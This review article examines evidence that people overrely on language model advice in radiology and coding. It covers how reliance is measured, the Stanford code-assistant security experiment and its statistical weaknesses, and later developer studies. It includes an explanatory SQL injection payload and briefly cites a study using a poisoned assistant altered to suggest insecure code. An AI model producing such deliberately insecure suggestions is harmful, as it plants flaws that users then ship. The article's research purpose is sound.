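# Evidence of overreliance on language model advice in coding, medicine and law

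## What overreliance on advice is and how it is measured

Language models generate text in response to written requests, and many people now use them for professional advice. A programmer might ask for code, a physician for a list of possible diagnoses, and a lawyer for court decisions that support an argument. In each case the model is an advisory system, meaning software whose output a person can check and then accept, change or reject before acting. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this arrangement in hospitals as a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, and warns that people do not always review well or consistently.

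Many schemes for rating software risk treat software that gives advice as less dangerous than software that controls something directly, because a person decides whether to act on the advice. The lower rating makes sense only if that person catches wrong advice often enough.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice that one could have rejected. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish both from trust because they are behaviors rather than feelings. Someone may have little trust in a system and still follow its advice to save time. The paper's example of overreliance is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it.

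Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people work with automated cockpit aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Later writers often use the term for the mistakes themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for instance, defines it as a tendency to over-rely. Distinguishing the tendency from the act is useful because a person with a strong automation bias who receives only correct advice never over-relies.

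### Four outcomes, and why acceptance is not enough

Advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Wrong advice caught |

Software can log the acceptance rate automatically, but this rate adds up the left-hand column and so combines the best outcome, accepting right advice, with the worst, accepting wrong advice. If two programmers each receive 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, one might accept only the 90 right ones while the other accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones. Both would have an acceptance rate of 90%, even though only the second let errors through.

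Looking only at wrong suggestions removes that problem, but people sometimes agree with wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment on breast imaging, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Under that rule, a trainee who had misread the image before looking at the suggestion counts as biased.

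Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, conclude that reliance has a meaning only where the person and the AI would have given different answers. They define the reliance level as

γ = Pr[ a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H ]

where y_H is the person's own answer, y_AI is the AI's, and a is the answer the person finally gives. To compute it, an experimenter has to know y_H, and the usual method is to ask for an answer first, show the advice, and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It permits a stricter count, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* uses: overreliance occurs only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches.

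Two things limit how well that method applies to programmers, physicians and lawyers. First, Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, not professionals. Second, the method depends on the advice arriving at a clear moment. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people work with a language model over many exchanges, and a user may keep one paragraph of an answer and discard the next, or adopt its framing while disputing its facts. As a result, there is often no "first answer" to record.

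Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out right. If a system is right 95% of the time, and a user who is right 70% of the time cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong, the user's best policy is to accept everything. The user then accepts every error the system makes, and the usual definition counts each one as overreliance. Guo and colleagues would instead compare the user's reliance level with that of an ideally rational person who has the same information. They then split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. This is a fair account of what a sensible user should do. But an accepted error can harm a patient or mislead a court even if accepting it was a reasonable bet, and that harm is more relevant for judging a safeguard.

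### Three comparisons

Most studies compare finished answers across conditions, and what they can conclude depends on which conditions they chose.

A researcher who compares people with advice and people without it learns what the advice changed. If the advice was a natural mixture of right and wrong, the result is a net effect, in which help and harm partly cancel. To isolate the harm, the researcher looks only at cases where the advice was wrong, often by planting seeded errors, meaning wrong advice that experimenters insert on purpose to see whether people catch it. The quantity of interest is then the added error:

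added error = share of wrong answers with wrong advice − share of wrong answers with no advice

with both shares taken on the same or equivalent cases. The subtraction removes the mistakes people would have made anyway.

In an early example reported by Skitka, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid did not announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, a difference of about 38 percentage points, although everyone could see the same instruments. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84, because it helped on most of the others. An advisory system can therefore improve its users' average performance and still cause a serious problem in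 the cases where it fails.

In a second design, everyone receives advice, and researchers compare the cases where it was wrong with the cases where it was right. This is easier to run because nobody has to work unaided, and it shows how closely people's answers follow the advice. It cannot measure added error, because the gap between the two sets of cases combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice, and separating them requires an unaided group. The gap may also reflect differences in difficulty between the cases.

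Comparing a person who uses the model against the model alone shows whether human review improves on the model's output. When each case has one right answer, the pair's accuracy minus the model's accuracy equals the share of cases where the person corrected a wrong suggestion minus the share where the person replaced a right suggestion with a wrong answer. Accepted errors don't affect this difference, so someone who approves everything scores the same as the model and appears neither helpful nor harmful. Guo and colleagues describe how this can lead researchers to contradictory conclusions. Researchers see a human-AI team do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people used the AI too little. They then find that most of the team's mistakes came from accepting bad recommendations, and conclude that people used it too much.

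In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither average isolates the cases where the AI was wrong.

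### A worked example from mammography

An experiment with radiologists, done before chatbots entered medical practice, shows how much the measurement of overreliance depends on the choice of comparison. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, May 2023) reports how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast imaging findings, and the radiologist then chose their own. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

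The experimenters sorted the readers by experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 inexperienced readers had an average of five months in mammography, the 11 moderately experienced readers 13 months, and the five very experienced readers almost 11 years.

| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
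|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was smaller among experienced readers, but it still occurred. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested a higher category than the image warranted.

The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use produce. Sánchez adds that the opening run of correct suggestions served to make the system credible, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that incorrect AI suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary screening.

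The table also doesn't show how much error the wrong suggestions added, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the 12 critical mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions added 40 points of error. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, the suggestions added 10 points. The full 60-point gap may overstate the harm. With right suggestions, readers with five months' experience did almost as well as readers with nearly 11 years', most likely because the suggestions improved the beginners' ratings.

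Later studies in radiology supplied the missing readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 experienced British screening readers assess 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, assess the same images with a commercial AI product. They deliberately chose many cases that the product got wrong. Where it had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, an added error of 32 percentage points. Where it had raised a false alarm, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy cases compared with 21% without it. Because the AI reading always came second, both changes could also have occurred if the readers had simply become slower to suspect cancer by then.

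*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but the paired design makes it possible to conclude that the false markings did not change the very experienced readers' rate on these scans, which the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not establish.

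### Why studies ask about confidence separately

Many experiments also ask people how sure they are of their answer or how much they trust the system. These ratings are useful, but they cannot replace a count of errors. Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, which is consistent with how they followed it. Skitka's students, by contrast, underrated their aid, judging its instructions correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, and they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Yet on the six events where the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed the aid about four times on average.

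Advice can also change how confident people are without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, includes cases in which trainees kept their reading of a mammogram but changed how sure they were of it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A score based on correct answers would miss this change, which may matter in practice because a physician who feels certain has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

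## The 2022 Stanford experiment on code assistants and security

In 2022, Perry, Srivastava and two colleagues at Stanford University ran one of the first controlled experiments on whether a language model makes people's code less secure. They measured the flaws in the code and the programmers' confidence in it. They posted the paper, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, that November and published the final version at a computer security conference in 2023.

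The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model built for writing code. OpenAI's public list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for it, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The results concern a model much weaker than current ones, and outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment with it.

### Participants, tasks and scoring

The researchers recruited 54 people from two large US universities and four companies. Each person first read a few lines of code containing a loop and had to pick the correct output. Some failed this check or quit, which left 47 people, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. The researchers assigned people at random, but with two-to-one odds of getting the assistant because they also wanted to study how people used it. Undergraduates made up 66% of the sample, graduate students 19% and professionals 15%.

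Participants had up to two hours and could look up anything in a web browser. The instructions described the problems as security-related, so both groups had a reason to watch for flaws. The assistant group also had a second window where they could type requests to the model and copy its output into their answers.

The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because they found its wording too vague. Two researchers examined every answer to the other five by hand and classified it as secure, partially secure or insecure. A further category covered answers that did not run or that they could not assess. When the two disagreed, three researchers met and decided by majority. Two researchers also watched the screen recordings to trace each mistake to the assistant, the internet or the participant.

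The experiment compared people who had advice from a model with people who did not. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the experiment measured the net effect of whatever the model produced.

### A security flaw step by step

One task asked for a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database table called STUDENTS. Such databases take commands in a language called SQL. This command adds a 20-year-old named Maria:

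```
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Maria', 20)
```

The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. A program has to build this command from whatever name a user types, and the simplest way is to join pieces of text:

```
"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"
```

This works for Maria. But suppose a malicious user types the following as a name:

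```
Maria', 20); DROP TABLE STUDENTS; --
```

The program pastes that text between the quotation marks and sends the database this:

```
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Maria', 20); DROP TABLE STUDENTS; -- ', 20)
```

The quotation mark after "Maria" ends the name early, and the bracket and semicolon end the command. The database then treats the next words as a second command, which deletes the whole table. The two hyphens turn the leftover characters into a comment, which the database ignores.

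Programmers call this attack SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes it to a failure to neutralize special elements, in this example the quotation mark. Some database software refuses to run two commands in one request, but an attacker can still use the same trick to alter the first command, for instance to add students who do not exist.

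The safe version leaves placeholders in the command and supplies the values separately:

```
command: "INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)"
values:  [name, age]
```

With a prepared statement, the database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the values, so it stores the attacker's text as a name. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same pattern in Java.

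Both versions add Maria correctly, so a programmer who tests the function with ordinary names will see no difference. To reject the unsafe version, the programmer has to know about the flaw and look for it. One participant in the experiment, an undergraduate with two years of programming experience, asked the assistant for a function to add the inputs to the table. The assistant returned a version that joined strings, and the participant copied it.

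### Results by task

The table shows the share of each group's answers that the researchers scored as secure or insecure. The remaining answers were partially secure, had lesser faults or could not be scored.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
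| Open files in one directory only | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (SQL) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% (7% in the text) |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The gap in insecure answers between people with and without the assistant was largest on the encryption task. People with the assistant more often used easily broken ciphers, such as ones that replace each letter with another. They were also less likely to include an authentication check, which lets the recipient detect whether someone has altered the message.

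For the signing task, participants wrote a function that produces a digital signature, a code proving who sent a message. The most common mistake in the assistant group was using a library, or package of ready-made code, with a poor source of random numbers. The assistant often chose libraries labelled insecure in their own documentation. However, partially secure answers were about as common with the assistant (61%) as without it (64%). The main difference was in the share of answers that did not run or could not be assessed, which was 36% with the assistant and 14% without. Much of the gap in secure answers may therefore reflect unusable code rather than working programs with hidden security flaws.

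The directory task required a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. The assistant's code often checked only that the requested path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../secrets.txt" passes that check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can also lead outside. A secure function works out the file's real location before checking it. Participants who did this either already knew the technique or found it online, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched the web less.

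For the SQL task, the text of the final paper gives injection flaws in 36% of answers with the assistant (12 of 33 people) and 7% without it (1 of 14). But the paper's results table lists 21% of the control group (3 of 14) as insecure, a category that on this task included only code open to SQL injection. The 7% figure also appears in the first version that Perry and colleagues posted in 2022, where it matches the table. They rescored some answers between the two versions, and they most likely updated the table but left the old figure in the text.

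The C task was inconclusive. Participants with the assistant had slightly more secure answers and fewer insecure ones, but they made more integer overflow mistakes, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. The assistant often returned JavaScript or Go when participants wanted C, and nobody copied its output directly. Some participants solved an easier problem, for example by leaving out the required commas, and so had fewer chances to make a security mistake. A C experiment by Sandoval and colleagues from the same period was also inconclusive.

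The screen recordings provide the closest thing to a count of overreliance. In the assistant group, 10 of the 12 injection flaws involved the assistant, as did most of the mistakes with symbolic links. This shows that people accepted flawed code, but some would have made the same mistake without the assistant, since half of the control group wrote insecure code for the directory task.

### Confidence and trust

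After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that their solution was correct and that it was secure. Those in the assistant group also rated how much they trusted the assistant to produce secure code.

On all five tasks, participants with the assistant rated their answers more secure on average than the control group did. The difference also appeared among participants whose code was insecure. On the encryption task, those with the assistant gave their insecure answers an average security rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

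The first version of the paper includes a fuller table of confidence ratings. On the encryption task, control participants with secure answers were more confident (3.43) than those with insecure answers (2.0). In the assistant group, participants with insecure answers were more confident (3.5) than those with secure answers (3.11). On the SQL task, participants with secure answers were more confident in both groups.

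On every task, people in the assistant group who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure answers. The average trust ratings on the directory task were 4.0 for people with insecure answers and 1.5 for people with secure answers. On the signing task, they were 3.53 and 1.0.

Perry and colleagues report no significance test for any of these differences in confidence or trust, and several of the averages come from very few people. Only two control participants wrote insecure encryption code. In the assistant group, four people gave secure answers to the directory task and one gave a secure answer to the signing task, so the trust rating of 1.0 is a single person's response. The assistant group's higher confidence on all five tasks is more persuasive than any one of these comparisons, but the same 47 people produced all five results, so a few unusually confident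 people in the assistant group could have raised its average every time.

The direction of causation is also unclear for trust. People who trusted the assistant less may have checked its code more carefully. But participants rated their trust after finishing each task, so finding a flaw may have lowered their trust.

### How much people changed the model's code

To measure how much participants edited the assistant's code, the researchers compared each final answer with the most similar code the assistant had produced for that participant. They counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to length. By this measure, 87% of secure answers required significant edits to the model's output. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near copies to heavily changed code.

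Perry and colleagues take this as a sign that secure answers may need informed changes from the user. That is plausible, but the measure cannot distinguish users who repaired the assistant's code from those who ignored it and wrote their own, because in both cases the final code differs greatly from the model's output. The result does suggest that copying the output unchanged seldom led to a secure answer.

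People with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs on the SQL task and 9% on the encryption task, compared with 25% and 22% for people without it. On the signing and directory tasks, the two groups copied at similar rates. Only 1% of requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety, although the instructions had described the problems as security-related.

### Testing the headline claim

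Perry and colleagues state in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". In statistics, "significant" usually means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant had no effect.

The paper contains two kinds of analysis, with different results. The first is a set of separate tests, each comparing the two groups on one outcome. The second is a set of logistic regressions that estimate how the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, after adjusting for whether participants were students, whether they had taken a security class, and their years of experience.

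Five regressions give five chances of a false positive, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter threshold for the smaller ones:

threshold for the i-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × i / 5

If none of the p-values is at or below its own threshold, none of the results counts as significant.

| Task | Outcome and p-value in separate test | Regression p-value | Corrected threshold |
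|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Insecure answers, 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | Secure answers, 0.039 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Directory | Mistakes with symbolic links, 0.019 | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| SQL | Injection flaws, 0.041 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| C | No p-value given | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| All tasks pooled | – | 0.056 | – |

No effect of the assistant passes its threshold. Encryption comes closest, and the pooled effect narrowly misses the usual 0.05.

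The significant results all come from the separate tests, and they concern a different outcome for each task: insecure answers for encryption, secure answers for signing, and one particular mistake for the directory task. With several security grades and a dozen types of mistake to compare, some p-values are likely to fall below 0.05 by chance, and the researchers describe a correction only for the regressions.

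Second, according to the final paper, these comparisons used a chi-squared test, which relies on an approximation that works poorly when some counts are very small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Applied to the same counts, it gives p-values of about 0.02 for insecure encryption answers and 0.07 for secure signing answers, so the encryption result remains reasonably strong. The SQL injection result depends on which of the paper's two figures is right. The p-value is 0.07 if one control participant had the flaw, as in the text, and about 0.5 if three did, as in the table.

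The assistant may still have been harmful. In the pooled regression, it cut the estimated odds of a secure answer roughly in half, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. That range includes serious harm but also, barely, no effect. The interval may be too narrow, because each person contributed five answers, which probably resemble one another, and the regression table lists no term to account for this.

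The data support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. People with this assistant tended to write less secure code on four of five tasks, with the best evidence for encryption. Even so, others repeated the stronger claim. A January 2023 Stanford news item about the experiment used the word "significantly", and a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website presented the paper under the title *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, with no mention of a particular model or group of users. More than three years later, *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) described the findings in this field as fragmented but still summarized the result without its statistical limits. Perry and colleagues were more careful in a 2023 workshop abstract, also titled *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*,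 where they wrote "less secure code" and left out "significantly".

### The sample and the interface

The small control group is the main reason for the uncertainty. Each of its 14 members accounts for seven percentage points, so the gap between 7% and 21% on the SQL task amounts to two people. Three secure signing answers out of 14 are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 51%. The researchers point out that their tests remain valid when the groups differ in size, but 14 people still give only a rough estimate of how programmers perform without help.

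Students may also behave differently from developers who use such tools at work. Perry and colleagues note that professionals may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code, whereas the participants' jobs and grades did not depend on their answers. Only seven participants were not students, six of them in the assistant group, so the experiment cannot show whether professionals write safer code.

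Long experience did not always help. The two most experienced participants, with 44 and 48 years of programming, both submitted flawed code from the assistant. One received a signing function that failed to run, added the missing line, wrote tests and submitted the function when it passed. The tests checked whether the function worked, so they did not detect the weakness in its random numbers. The other, who had taken a security class, received encryption code without the authentication tag, which reveals tampering, and assumed the tag was unnecessary.

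The interface also differed from ordinary programming tools. Participants worked in a custom application, running on the researchers' computer, that kept the assistant in its own window. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the separate window and the delay before each reply may have affected the results. It is hard to say in which direction. Having to copy code from another window might make people think before accepting it, so an assistant that inserts suggestions directly into a program could lead to more overreliance. But a professional's usual editor may flag insecure code or show a library's warnings, and a company may require a colleague to review the code before anyone uses it.

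## Later experiments with developers

The Stanford experiment had a small control group and few professionals, so its result needed testing with other people, tasks and models. Later experiments with ordinary assistants have not reproduced the drop in code security. Two of them, from 2026, also suggest that developers overrate the security of their code whether or not they use an assistant.

### Early comparisons

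In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory mistakes easily become security flaws. They randomly assigned students to work with or without suggestions from an OpenAI code model in their editor. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 produced code to analyze. Those with the assistant made critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group's. Within the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

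In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to solve two C problems, one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and the other without it. Average security scores were almost equal, at 65.2 out of 100 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Copilot users did better on the harder problem, but only 18 people across both conditions produced a working solution to it.

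Neither experiment controlled what the assistant suggested. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh and colleagues came closer to a seeded-error design by using a poisoned assistant, meaning one altered to suggest insecure code. According to a summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 30 professional developers took part, and those with the poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. This result shows that professionals do not reliably filter out bad suggestions, but it does not show how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

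### Freelancers with and without Gemini

Jost and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments themselves. They recruited developers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and analyzed data from 159 of them, 53 in each of three groups. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, which ran on a different model. The 159 developers had an average of 6.5 years of development experience; 91 were mainly freelancers and 37 worked in industry.

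Participants built part of a small website in Python where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. The instructions asked everyone to pay attention to security. Two researchers reviewed each program by hand and gave one point for each of five protections:

- storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse
- preventing SQL injection
- preventing cross-site scripting, in which a page displays text typed by a visitor and the browser runs it as code
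- preventing cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend
- checking that input has the expected form

Among programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The table shows the share of working programs with each flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
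|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checking | 83% | 90% | 78% |

SQL injection vulnerabilities were less common with Gemini, the opposite of the Stanford result. Nearly everyone, with or without Gemini, left the site open to request forgery.

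The overall difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.077). After adjusting for experience, workload and confidence in one's own security skills, the estimated chance of passing any one check was 36% without AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini. The odds of passing were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.31 times as high with free Gemini (0.88 to 1.93). The result for paid Gemini was no longer significant after Jost and colleagues corrected for comparing three pairs of groups (p = 0.065). These intervals are hard to reconcile with a harm as large as the Stanford data allowed, although the two experiments scored security differently.

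The main weakness is that participants worked remotely, and the researchers checked which tools they had used only by asking them afterwards. Based on the answers, they excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished: 7 in the control group who had used AI, and 23 in the Gemini groups who had used no AI or the wrong tool. If any control participants used AI without admitting it, the groups would look more alike than they should. The exclusions also removed people who were given Gemini but preferred to work without it, and these people may differ from the others as programmers.

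The security analysis excluded a further 21 people because their programs did not work. That left 138, fewer than the 159 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Gemini has no effect, and the averages lean towards a benefit.

Jost and colleagues put more weight on programming experience, which did have a significant effect. Their text gives an odds ratio of 1.43 in one sentence and a 23% increase in another. The results table matches the second figure, with an odds ratio of 1.23 for each additional standard deviation of experience, or roughly five years. They conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience, which may be true, but the experiment didn't test this directly. In the same table, the estimated effect of paid Gemini is larger than that of five extra years of programming.

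The benefit may depend on security background. People with no security experience averaged 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with experience averaged 1.81 and 2.00. These subgroups had only 19 to 31 members each, so the pattern needs a separate test.

### Professionals and security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, controlled more tightly which tools participants used. Their 44 professional developers, recruited on the Freelancer website, worked on remote machines that recorded their screens. Each person did one Java task with Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without any AI. The researchers varied the order and which task each person did with Copilot, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without. They excluded another five people for breaking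 the rules, for example by appearing to use AI when it was not allowed.

In the simpler task, developers wrote a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and a safe program checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server. Java's standard library does the first check by default, but in this task developers had to add the second themselves. Without it, an attacker who holds a valid certificate for some other website can pose as the server and read the traffic.

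The harder task used OAuth, a system that lets a program access someone's account without their password. The developers' program had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. To get access, the program sends the user to a Google sign-in page. Once the user agrees, Google returns a temporary code, which the program exchanges for a token that opens the mailbox. Current guidance calls for a safeguard called PKCE, which ties the code to the program that requested it so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

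| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working solution, connection task | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time, connection task | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Working solution, OAuth task | 10 of 22 (45%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Average time, OAuth task | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot helped people finish the tasks, and the improvement was significant on the OAuth task (p = 0.007), but it did not make their code secure. Nobody, with or without Copilot, checked the server's name or used PKCE. On the connection task, 19 people without Copilot and 18 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Two people without Copilot and one with it wrote code that accepted any certificate.

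When every solution fails, a count of fully secure programs cannot show whether one condition is better than the other. The counts of individual flaws are a little more informative, and they were similar or slightly lower with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk compared with unaided work. That holds for each program, but Copilot also doubled the number of working OAuth programs, all of which had flaws. Programs that don't run cannot expose anyone's mailbox, so if companies use the working ones without further review, an assistant could increase the amount of insecure software in use without increasing the flaws per program.

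The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Five more copied a sentence from the task description that mentioned a secure connection. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to review its code against security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing name checks. It never mentioned PKCE. A developer who had asked for such a review would therefore have caught only some of the flaws.

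### Does an assistant cause false confidence?

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they believed they had solved it securely. None had, yet few said so.

| Developer's view of own solution | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, connection task | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Secure, OAuth task | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Not secure, connection task | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
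| Not secure, OAuth task | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Across both tasks, developers considered 31 of 44 solutions secure with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. On the OAuth task, 14 developers working without Copilot said they had solved the problem securely, but only 10 had working code.

Perry and colleagues reported that people with an assistant were more likely to believe they had written secure code, and later papers often cite this as evidence that assistants cause false confidence. In the new figures, people who used an assistant did overrate their code, but they overrated their unaided work just as often, so the figures do not support the idea that the assistant is the cause. A study that surveyed only Copilot users would have found widespread false confidence and might have attributed it to Copilot.

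Developers recognized eight insecure solutions when working alone and three when working with Copilot, a difference in the direction Perry and colleagues would predict. Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these ratings, but with 44 solutions in each condition they could have missed a moderate one. Some of the eight may also have come from people who knew their OAuth code was unfinished. Because no solution was secure, the experiment cannot show whether Copilot makes it harder for people to tell their good code from their bad code, which is the more worrying possibility.

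The Gemini experiment had a similar result. Participants rated the security of their own code at 5.23 on a seven-point scale without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, while their programs scored about two points out of five for security. Confidence rose slightly across the groups, but so did the security scores. Most likely, developers judge security poorly in general, and using an assistant makes little difference.

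### Misjudging the time saved

Developers can also be wrong about whether an assistant helps them at all. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. The outcome was the change in average completion time:

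change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Their error was specific to the tool, because they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

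These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The trial measured time, not errors, so it isn't direct evidence about overreliance. It does show that experienced people can use a tool for weeks, reject much of what it produces and still misjudge how much it helps them.

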